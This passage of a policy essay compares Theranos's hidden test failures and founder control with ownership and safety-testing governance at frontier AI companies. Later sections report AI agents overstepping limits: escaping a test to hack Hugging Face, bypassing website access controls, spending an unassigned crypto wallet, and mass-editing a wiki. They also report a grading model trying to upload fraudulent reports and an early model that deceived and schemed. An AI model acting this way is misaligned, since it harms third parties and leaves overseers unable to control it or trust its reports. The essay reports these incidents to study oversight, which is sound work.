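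Cash pressure is a good explanation for the launch, when Theranos could have run out of money within months, but it fits later events less well. Investors put in more than $700 million over the next two years, enough for more than six years at the company's 2013 rate of spending. Even so, Holmes said on television in October 2015 that every test could run on a Theranos device. The financial claims also remained unrealistic. Documents that Holmes and Balwani gave RDV, the DeVos family's investment firm, projected a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015, but Theranos reported less than $2 million in total income to the tax authorities that year, according to Nguyen.

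The employees who objected are weak evidence that money explains what happened at Theranos. If they had few or no stock options, they had little to gain from keeping quiet. But they also had other reasons to speak up, because they saw the failures themselves and Rosendorff was legally responsible for the results. If any of them held options and objected anyway, that is evidence that a small stake doesn't always keep people quiet.

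Regulators affected how Theranos handled its device's failures. Holmes still had her shares and her votes when Theranos voided its Edison results in March 2016, but two months earlier CMS, the federal lab regulator, had found that problems at the company's lab put patients in immediate jeopardy. The value of her stake had also started to fall after the press reports of 2015, so hiding the failures no longer protected as much money.

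### What the verdicts show about intent

Holmes's jury found that she had meant to deceive investors, and at least one juror thought she had been sincere about the technology. Wayne Kaatz told ABC News that he and the other jurors respected her belief in it and thought "she still believes in it", ABC7 Chicago reported. They convicted her partly because she had "final approval" over what investors received. They also found most of her testimony hard to believe and rated her credibility two out of four. Rosendorff was among the witnesses they gave a four.

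The acquittals on the patient counts do not show that Holmes thought the tests were accurate. Kaatz said the jury acquitted her because she was "one step removed" from the patients. Another juror, Susanna Stefanek, said the jurors thought the laboratory was badly run but saw no proof that Holmes had planned to make patients pay for flawed tests, according to Business Insider (2022). The jury reached no verdict on the counts involving the three investors who bought in late 2013. Kaatz voted to convict on those counts, so the lack of a verdict does not mean that the whole jury believed Holmes.

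Neither jury had to decide why the defendants lied. Wire fraud is a crime whether the money is for the defendant or the company, so the convictions don't show whether they lied out of greed or to keep Theranos alive. At sentencing, Judge Davila asked whether the cause was hubris or "intoxication with the fame", but he didn't answer the question.

### Studies of investigators who own stock

*Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined 509 randomized trials from three leading medical journals. It counted a trial as favorable if the new treatment did significantly better than the alternative on the main outcome. Of the 81 trials in which an author declared stock in the company that funded the work, 61 (75%) were favorable. The rate for the other 428 works out to 40%.

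Companies and universities fund different kinds of trials, so the researchers adjusted for funding and for the authors' other financial ties. The odds of a favorable result were still 3.5 times as high when an author owned stock (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 7.9). A trial that would otherwise have a 40% chance of a favorable result would then have a chance of about 70%, or anywhere from 51% to 84% across the interval. Being an employee of the company made no clear difference after the adjustment, which suggests that owning stock may matter more than drawing a salary. But the same people often have both, and Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado warned against reading too much into the separate figures.

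*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in 195 drug trials. About 78% of the trials whose lead investigators had ties to the drug's manufacturer had positive results, compared with 52% of the rest. After adjustment for funding, the odds of a positive result were 3.6 times as high for trials with such ties. Only 10% of the investigators held stock, though, so most of the ties were of other kinds, such as consulting payments and speaking fees.

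Some studies have found no effect. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand-surgery trials, found no link between conflicts of interest and results that favored the funder. An earlier study of major heart trials found no such link for stock ownership.

All of these studies measure something milder than fraud. A favorable result may be correct, and investigators may buy stock in a company because they have good reason to think its drug works. Companies may leave unfavorable trials unpublished or choose a weak treatment for comparison. The trial guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a conflict of interest as a risk of undue influence, "not indicative of actual wrongdoing". Ahn and colleagues did cite a 2002 survey in which 15.5% of National Institutes of Health scientists admitted changing a study's design,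 methods or results under pressure from a funder, but some of those changes may have been harmless.

The studies make it plausible that equity affected how Theranos judged borderline results, such as the tests that barely met its formula, but they provide little evidence that equity leads people to put another company's logo on a report.

### One company, chosen because it failed

People study Theranos because it collapsed. There are no trials and few books about founder-controlled companies that tested their products honestly or quietly dropped the ones that failed. Google, Facebook and Snap also gave their founders extra votes, as Knowledge at Wharton noted, so the share structure alone cannot predict a fraud like this one.

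Theranos alone cannot show whether founder control makes a company more likely to mislead people about its tests. Suppose 2% of founder-controlled companies do so, and 2% of companies run by hired managers. Founder control would then make no difference, but a writer who looked only at Theranos would find a controlling founder and a fraud, and could easily conclude that one had caused the other. Theranos would look the same if the rate for founder-controlled companies were 10%.

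It is also hard to separate the effect of Holmes's equity from other influences within the Theranos case, because she had a large stake and control, seemed to believe in the technology, and was short of money, all at the same time. The Class B shares gave her more votes without a larger stake, but this does little to isolate the effect of control, because she already had a majority and the misleading claims had begun years earlier.

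### How to separate equity from control

Drug research offers a model for isolating a single cause. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, so the drugs' quality could not explain differences in the results. ScienceBlog reported that Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Differences in how researchers ran the trials did not account for the general pattern of sponsors' drugs doing better, though unpublished trials were an important part of it.

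A similar study of blood-testing companies would need to include every company that launched a test in a given period, before anyone knew which would fail. An independent laboratory would run the same patients' blood on each company's device and on a standard machine, and compare the device's accuracy with the company's own figures. Researchers would then look for larger exaggerations in four groups:

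| | Founder can outvote everyone else | Board can remove the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Founder has a large stake | Equity and control | Equity only |
| Founder has a small stake | Control only | Neither |

If exaggeration rose with the founder's stake even where the board could remove the founder, equity would be the likelier cause, but control would be likelier if exaggeration rose with voting power among founders with similar stakes. The researchers would also have to record how many months of cash each company had left when it validated its tests, because a company short of cash might exaggerate no matter who owned it.

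Sunset clauses, which end a founder's extra votes on a date fixed years earlier, could provide an even closer comparison. The founder's control falls overnight but their stake stays the same, so researchers could compare the company's test reports from before and after. But founders who agree to such a clause may already be more willing to accept oversight, so the results might not apply to someone like Holmes.

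## Who owns frontier AI companies and who approves their safety tests

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX are frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's seven founders own about an eighth of the company and hold just over half of the general shareholder vote, but a separate trust elects most of its directors. OpenAI's chief executive owns almost none of the company, and a nonprofit appoints its board. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, founders control the shareholder vote, much as Holmes did at Theranos.

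### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven founders keep control through a single Class F share, which belongs to a company they own, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide and no claim on profits. The Class A shares, which anyone can buy, divide the other 49.9%, however many there are.

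Holmes would have lost her majority if her stake had fallen below about 1%. Anthropic's Class F share has no such minimum. New stock can't dilute it, and the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how to use it. It expires only after the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Unlike Holmes, however, the Anthropic founders need each other's agreement. If most of them can't agree on a vote, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders.

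The founders also own Class A shares, so they have more than 50.1% of the vote if they act together. Amazon and Google own 28% of the stock between them, and their shares carry no general vote, so the founders' 12.6% of the stock is at least 17% of the Class A shares. This adds almost nine percentage points to the founders' vote, bringing it to about 59%.

The main check on them is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, as Zinner explained in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. Trustees choose new trustees and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trust's share carries no claim on profits, so a higher share price does not make the trust richer.

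Four of the five trustee positions were filled in late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. The other two are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), called the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Theranos's board similarly had eminent directors who knew little about laboratory medicine. The trustees have an easier task, though, because they choose directors and do not have to judge a model themselves.

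Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a check on founders who act alone, but a weaker one when employees side with them. That could easily happen in a dispute about a delayed release, because both groups own stock.

Anthropic depends on suppliers for computing power and financing, which gives Amazon and Google another kind of influence. Their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner pointed out that having these contract rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Anthropic is also much less short of cash than Theranos was in 2013. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and about $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, 2026.

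### OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, became a for-profit business in October 2025, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake. Microsoft has 27%, but only the Foundation appoints the board, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, has said that OpenAI will still have a nonprofit in charge if it sells shares to the public. He has ruled out a public sale in 2026, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026).

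The Foundation has a large financial interest in the company it oversees. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI equity worth about $140 billion and rights to another $27 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It started that year with about $14 million on hand, so nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock. A 10% fall in the value of its holdings would cost it about $17 billion, about 400 times what it gave away in grants in 2025.

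The Foundation's directors do not own that money, so their incentive is weaker than Holmes's was. But they plan to spend it on disease research and on reducing the harms of AI, so a director could sincerely believe that a higher share price serves the mission. Anthropic's trust does not have this incentive.

A board can have the power to dismiss a chief executive and still find it hard to use. Theranos's directors decided to remove Holmes in 2008 but changed their minds after about two hours with her. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman had no controlling block of votes, so voting rights alone don't determine whether a board can remove a chief executive.

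### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. The founders' shares at both companies carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026. SpaceX listed on the stock market that June at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

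| Company | Who controls the shareholder vote | Separate body meant to limit the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The seven founders, mainly through the Class F share | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | No single executive | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | None |
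| SpaceX | Elon Musk | None |

The three companies without a separate body have the voting arrangements closest to those of Theranos, but their founders' wealth depends less on AI. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. A failed safety test would threaten one part of the business, whereas Theranos had little to sell except its blood tests.

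Founder control has also become common. About 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, up from about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cited. Ritter found that technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This is a fair argument that founder control can be good for shareholders, but it is poor evidence about honesty, because a company that hides a bad test can also rise in value for three years, as Theranos did.

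### What the leaders' stakes are worth

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at $85 a share, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026). Such nearly equal stakes are unusual for a Silicon Valley company. Together they are worth about $142 billion. Amazon and Google's combined 28% is worth $316 billion, which implies that the founders own about 12.6% of the stock.

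| Person | Share of the company | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Anthropic founder | About 1.8% | About $20 billion | November 20, 2026 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | About 3.5% | Nearly $30 billion | May 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | No direct stake | Undisclosed, held through an old investment | October 2026 |
| Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos | About half | About $4.5 billion | Peak valuation |

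An Anthropic founder with less than 2% of the company therefore has more than four times as much money at stake as Holmes had with half of Theranos. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, that founder has a stronger incentive to hide a failed test than Holmes did, though each extra billion matters less to someone who already has several.

The founders can also see the value of their shares change from day to day, while Holmes had no daily share price to watch. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, as Cameron reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026), and at $88.91 on the second, so each founder lost about $2 billion on paper.

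Each Anthropic founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million. Holmes never sold any of her stock, but the Anthropic sales are very weak evidence about the founders' confidence, since each founder kept more than 98% of their shares.

Brockman disclosed his stake in May 2026, during a trial over Musk's claim that Brockman and Altman had betrayed OpenAI's founding purpose as a nonprofit. Brockman said he had not invested any of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). OpenAI's valuation was then $852 billion. Musk's lawyer read from a journal in which Brockman had written in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The lawyer also asked why Brockman had not given most of the money to the Foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*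 (2026). The journal entry is evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich, but it is not direct evidence of how he judges safety tests.

### Pledges and a chief executive without shares

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In its filing, the company describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding. If the founders do so, each will keep shares worth about $4 billion at $85 a share, close to what Holmes's stake was worth at its peak.

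A pledge reduces what a founder personally gains from a high share price, but a founder who plans to give $16 billion to charity still has a reason to want those shares to hold their value. The founder may also find it easier to justify a risky release for a good cause than for personal gain. The pledges also don't change voting control. After giving away 80%, the founders would own about 2.5% of Anthropic and still hold the Class F share.

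Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million shares without general voting rights into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $72 billion at the same price.

Altman has gone further than a pledge by holding no direct equity in OpenAI. He has only a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. Dina reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026) that he now regrets going without equity. He called it "trust-destroying" because most people don't think that way and look for another motive. When an interviewer suggested that his motive was power, he said that "would be closer to true" and added that he wanted to have the most interesting job in the world and leave a mark.

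If equity was the main cause of what happened at Theranos, Altman should be under less pressure than Brockman or the Anthropic founders to release a doubtful model. But his answer supports the view that money was only part of the cause. Judge Davila wondered whether Holmes had been intoxicated by fame, and a chief executive with no shares can still want fame, influence or a place in history. Altman also works with colleagues who own stock, so OpenAI is a poor example of a company without that incentive.

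### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company judges a new model. OpenAI wrote it partly to comply with Californian and European rules. It counts a harm as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

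OpenAI divides most of these risks into capability tiers. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model offers roughly the help a person could find in public sources, or technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are still provisional. For manipulation, OpenAI expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

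Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities. It decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a higher tier. It is unclear whether Theranos also set its error limits in advance.

Besides the score, OpenAI considers attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave, advice from specialists and sometimes tests by outsiders, and then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgment is unavoidable, because a model can do well on a test for reasons unrelated to the danger. But judgment also gives a company in a hurry more room to reach the answer it wants than a fixed formula would.

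The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards the model needs. According to OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why and what would invalidate that reasoning. It publishes details of the assessment when it releases the model.

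| Step | Who is responsible | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds | OpenAI, with board committee oversight of major changes | Regulators and experts may comment |
| Run the tests | OpenAI | Independent evaluators may take part |
| Recommend safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Experts may advise |
| Approve or reject the recommendation | OpenAI's leadership | None required |
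| Oversee the decision | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Foundation directors serve on it |

Theranos's laboratory director formally had to approve each testing procedure before staff used it. OpenAI's advisory group only makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. OpenAI's board can overrule leadership, but its members depend on the company for information about a model, just as Theranos's directors depended on Holmes. Unlike those directors, they have a committee whose job is to ask for that information.

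OpenAI can also change its own thresholds. Executives and the heads of its safety teams can propose a change, the legal department manages the process, and the board committee reviews major updates. OpenAI has promised to publish such updates and the reasons for them within 30 days. Anyone can compare two published versions of OpenAI's framework, whereas Theranos's lenient formula appeared only in internal reports.

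### When a low score is the good result

A Theranos test had to do well in validation before the laboratory used it. But an AI model looks safer when it does badly on tests for dangerous capabilities, so careless testing favors release.

Suppose a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks would put a model in Tier 3, and the model scores 50% on the first test. With better tools and more tries at each task, the same model might score 65%. A company that stopped after the first test would accurately report a score below the threshold.

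OpenAI acknowledges this problem. It treats a single round of testing as showing a lower limit on what a model can do, and it has treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule that out. In August 2026 it reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the level of cyber capability at which OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development as well as before release (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Unlike Theranos, which kept its Edison failures from investors and patients, OpenAI published a finding that could have delayed its product, though outsiders could not check whether it had left out others.

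The company has since extended its checks to earlier stages. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing a major training run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Under the policy described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

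These reviews could catch a problem well before launch, when a delay is easier to accept. But OpenAI still conducts the reviews itself, and a safety case that the developer both writes and judges has the same weakness as a Theranos validation report.

### What outside evaluators can check

OpenAI's framework makes the use of outside evaluators optional. The company wrote that it "may solicit" advice from external experts, including independent evaluators, and may ask them to test safeguards on models near a new tier. It credits one such organization, METR, with first proposing the kind of policy its approach draws on. The framework does not specify how long before release an evaluator gets access, which version of a model it sees, who pays, or whether it may publish freely.

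These terms all affect how useful an outside test is. The FDA cleared a Theranos test on a machine that never ran a patient's sample, and an evaluator who sees only an early version of a model could likewise approve a version the public never uses. Tests run with a model's safeguards on may also miss abilities that a determined attacker could later bring out.

The amount of testing matters most for rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with time for 500 attempts has about a 39% chance of seeing it. With 3,000 attempts the chance is about 95%. A company could therefore invite a respected evaluator, allow a few days of access and truthfully announce that the evaluator had found nothing.

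An evaluator's freedom to publish its findings is just as important. Investors who relied on the report with Pfizer's logo had not heard that a Pfizer scientist had rejected its conclusions. An AI evaluator that needs the developer's consent to publish, or hopes for access to the next model, would have a reason to keep quiet about poor results.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic intends to have embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. They could see abandoned tests and failed runs as well as the finished report. None of the outsiders who vouched for Theranos saw that much. The evaluators would still need Anthropic's permission to be there. Mowshowitz also read the filing as saying that Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did.

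## What Theranos does and does not imply for AI companies

Most of the practices that hid the Edison's failures have at least a partial counterpart at AI companies. But no court has found that a frontier AI company faked its safety results. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published many unfavorable findings about themselves, whereas Theranos admitted its failures only after federal inspectors found them.

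### Who makes the comparison

Constantin (2026), in *Theranos whistleblower says AI lab NDAs are 'likely illegal'*, reported that Tyler Shultz, the former Theranos employee, told a podcast that AI companies can easily fake abilities they don't have. He was mostly worried about investors, who struggle to tell a new technology from a thin layer on top of ChatGPT. His warning applies more to young startups than to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models anyone can use.

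In an essay from around October 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus mostly rejected the analogy between OpenAI and Theranos. He wrote that OpenAI ships products and customers can "decide for themselves" whether they work. He thought the company was more like WeWork, a real business that investors had overvalued. However, an OpenAI employee's graph with no label on its vertical axis did remind him of Theranos.

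Marcus's point is sound for what a model can do but less reassuring about safety, because a dangerous failure may appear once in many thousands of uses, or only when a skilled attacker looks for it. Theranos's customers could also try its product, but most of them could not tell whether a result was wrong.

Two years later Marcus was harsher about Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be gone in under a decade. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* that such promises "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". But Amodei was making a forecast, while Holmes told investors that her device was already running tests it could not run. A foolish forecast is not necessarily fraud, and this one had nothing to do with safety tests.

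### Changing the threshold

Theranos chose a rule that allowed it to accept tests most laboratories would have rejected. OpenAI also writes its own safety requirements, and in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework it reserved the right to relax them if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI set conditions for making such an adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met these conditions.

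A company can also apply its rules more strictly than it has to. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which are meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to develop biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them and called the step precautionary and provisional. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude 4 You* that a model that might need the protections soon needs them already. The equivalent for Theranos would have been to hold back the five of the Edison's twelve tests whose sigma values were barely above the company's threshold.

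### Testing one version and releasing another

Outside evaluators often test an early version of an AI model because they need access before the developer finishes training. Like the FDA's clearance of the Theranos herpes test, their results may not apply to the product people use.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived and schemed too readily. Anthropic released a later version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that the company had since dealt with the fault. If so, Apollo's result was out of date by the launch, and a reassuring result from the same early version would have been too.

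Anthropic did publish Apollo's advice, though, whereas Theranos's investors had not heard about the Pfizer scientist's objections.

The version of an AI model that a company tests is sometimes more dangerous than the one it releases. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were running without the safeguards used on released versions, which is standard for such tests. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Testing a model without its safeguards cannot show how well they work, so an evaluator needs to test both versions.

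### Testing in a hurry

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. They were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test. OpenAI's staff did not notice the escape until Hugging Face's disclosure, one of the company's engineers told a security conference, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, in which they cited the New York Times.

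The exchange sounds a lot like Holmes telling Surekha Gangakhedkar that she "didn't have much of a choice" about the launch, but the evidence for it is weaker. Gangakhedkar testified under oath, whereas the OpenAI account comes from a letter about a newspaper report. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic. The company also replayed the Hugging Face breach with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the two employees were right that better monitoring would help.

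OpenAI has no controlling founder, and its chief executive has no direct stake. If the account is accurate, a company can cut testing short to meet a launch date even without a leader who has Holmes's control and ownership. Money could still be a cause, since other OpenAI executives own stock. But the example counts against blaming founder control alone.

### Outside testers and their access

Johns Hopkins reviewed Theranos's technology without ever receiving a device. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave much more access to the evaluator METR and to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but only for six days. Critics complained that METR had too little time and access, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI and two independent research firms then published their reports on the same day in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms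 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The outside reports were independent in that OpenAI did not write them, but OpenAI decided how much time the investigators had. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents. Those standards would help inform the public, but they would not settle how much investigators get to see.

Anthropic agreed to better terms with METR for the review of its own four incidents. METR has eight weeks, which the two can extend, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees are also allowed to share confidential information with METR. The review was useful before METR had reported anything. While assembling transcripts for it, Anthropic came across a set that its own search had missed and found the fourth incident in them.

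Payment can also weaken a test's independence. Epoch AI, a research organization, built a hard mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, and in December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and that Epoch was holding some back, but admitted it should have been more open. The benchmark measures mathematical ability rather than safety, and the score may well have been right. Still, many people had thought FrontierMath was an independent test, much as Theranos's investors had thought the Pfizer report was Pfizer's own work.

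### Agreements to keep quiet

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision allowing it and was embarrassed by it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such a provision. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual.

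Theranos relied on legal threats, which cost Shultz's family at least $400,000, and it probably had no stock to take back from him or Erika Cheung. OpenAI could have taken back $2 million in vested shares from a researcher, five times what the Shultz family spent, without going to court. Employee equity can therefore keep people quiet even after they leave, regardless of how much of the company the founder owns. OpenAI gave up the practice within about a week of the first report, while Theranos kept up its threats for months.

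A newer dispute is harder to judge. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. They deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for being outspoken. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. Nobody has published exactly what the three shared, so the case could be retaliation or an ordinary breach of company rules.

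### Findings the companies published against themselves

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of actions Claude had taken without permission, including running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and said that the real-world impact was minimal.

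A week later OpenAI's public list of misbehaving agents had reached 19 cases. In one, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. In both cases the model had written down doubts before going ahead, and OpenAI published that too.

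In 2025, Anthropic revealed that a model had tried to report apparent wrongdoing by its users during tests. Theranos made no comparable disclosure of its own accord. According to Fortune (2025), many people on social media took Anthropic's disclosure as a reason to distrust the company. A company that expected the same reaction might well disclose less.

The lists are incomplete, however. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, and it discovered or disclosed them months later. It also did not disclose that agents had taken over a German wiki until outside researchers documented more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. Readers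 of OpenAI's page cannot tell how many cases it recorded but did not publish.

Outsiders found the wiki edits because the agents had left them on a public website. Outsiders can also run as many tests as they like on a released model, which nobody could do with an Edison. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so access to released models would not have revealed the problem.

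### No reference value

If two laboratories test the same blood for vitamin D and one reports three times as much as the other, at least one of them is wrong, and an established method can usually show which. Companies' estimates of many AI risks cannot be checked this way, because nobody knows the true probability that, for example, a model will deceive its users or break into a system next year.

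Suppose a company runs a model through 1,000 tests and the model never does anything dangerous. The true rate of dangerous actions could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). If people give the model a million similar tasks a day, that allows up to about 3,000 dangerous actions a day. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. Anthropic says that building evaluations that show how a model will typically behave after release is an open research problem.

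Anthropic's account of the four incidents shows how difficult this is. In July it wrote that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation for the worst case, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic now thought the model had read the evidence in a biased way that let it carry on. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model claimed to believe, and that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. This looks like an honest mistake, since Anthropic corrected it and published the transcript. But a company that wanted a convenient excuse could have written the same thing in July, and outsiders could not have told the difference.

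The tools used to test AI models can also misbehave. OpenAI uses AI models to grade other models, and its grader did not consistently mark down the agent that took the hospital data. On October 6, another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) criticizes AI companies for not allowing enough for what they don't know. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, contrasts them with mature industries, which assume they have missed something important and plan for it. Theranos had less excuse than AI companies, because it had the reference values and could see that its device's results didn't match them.

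Some AI safety claims can be checked much like a blood test. An outside laboratory can test whether a model exploits a known software flaw, or whether its safeguards block a fixed list of dangerous requests. But fraud in claims about a model's intentions would be very hard to find or prove.

### What outside checks would have caught at Theranos

The table imagines that each AI measure had a counterpart for blood testing in 2013.

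| Check | Status in early December 2026 | Would it have exposed the Edison? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Possibly, if Theranos had to publish its acceptance rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No, because Theranos had too little revenue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes, if the auditor used an outside standard |
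| Federal Trade Commission's demands | Investigation open | Probably, but after patients had used the service |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably, before or soon after the launch |

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Stephen Master noticed Theranos's lenient formula by reading the company's documents, and any laboratory specialist could have noticed it too if Theranos had published it. But under a similar law, Theranos might have published a general promise of accuracy without the formula.

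Incident reports would probably have helped less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws the United States has passed so far would not cover incidents like the German wiki. A law aimed at catastrophes would not have covered a wrong thyroid result either.

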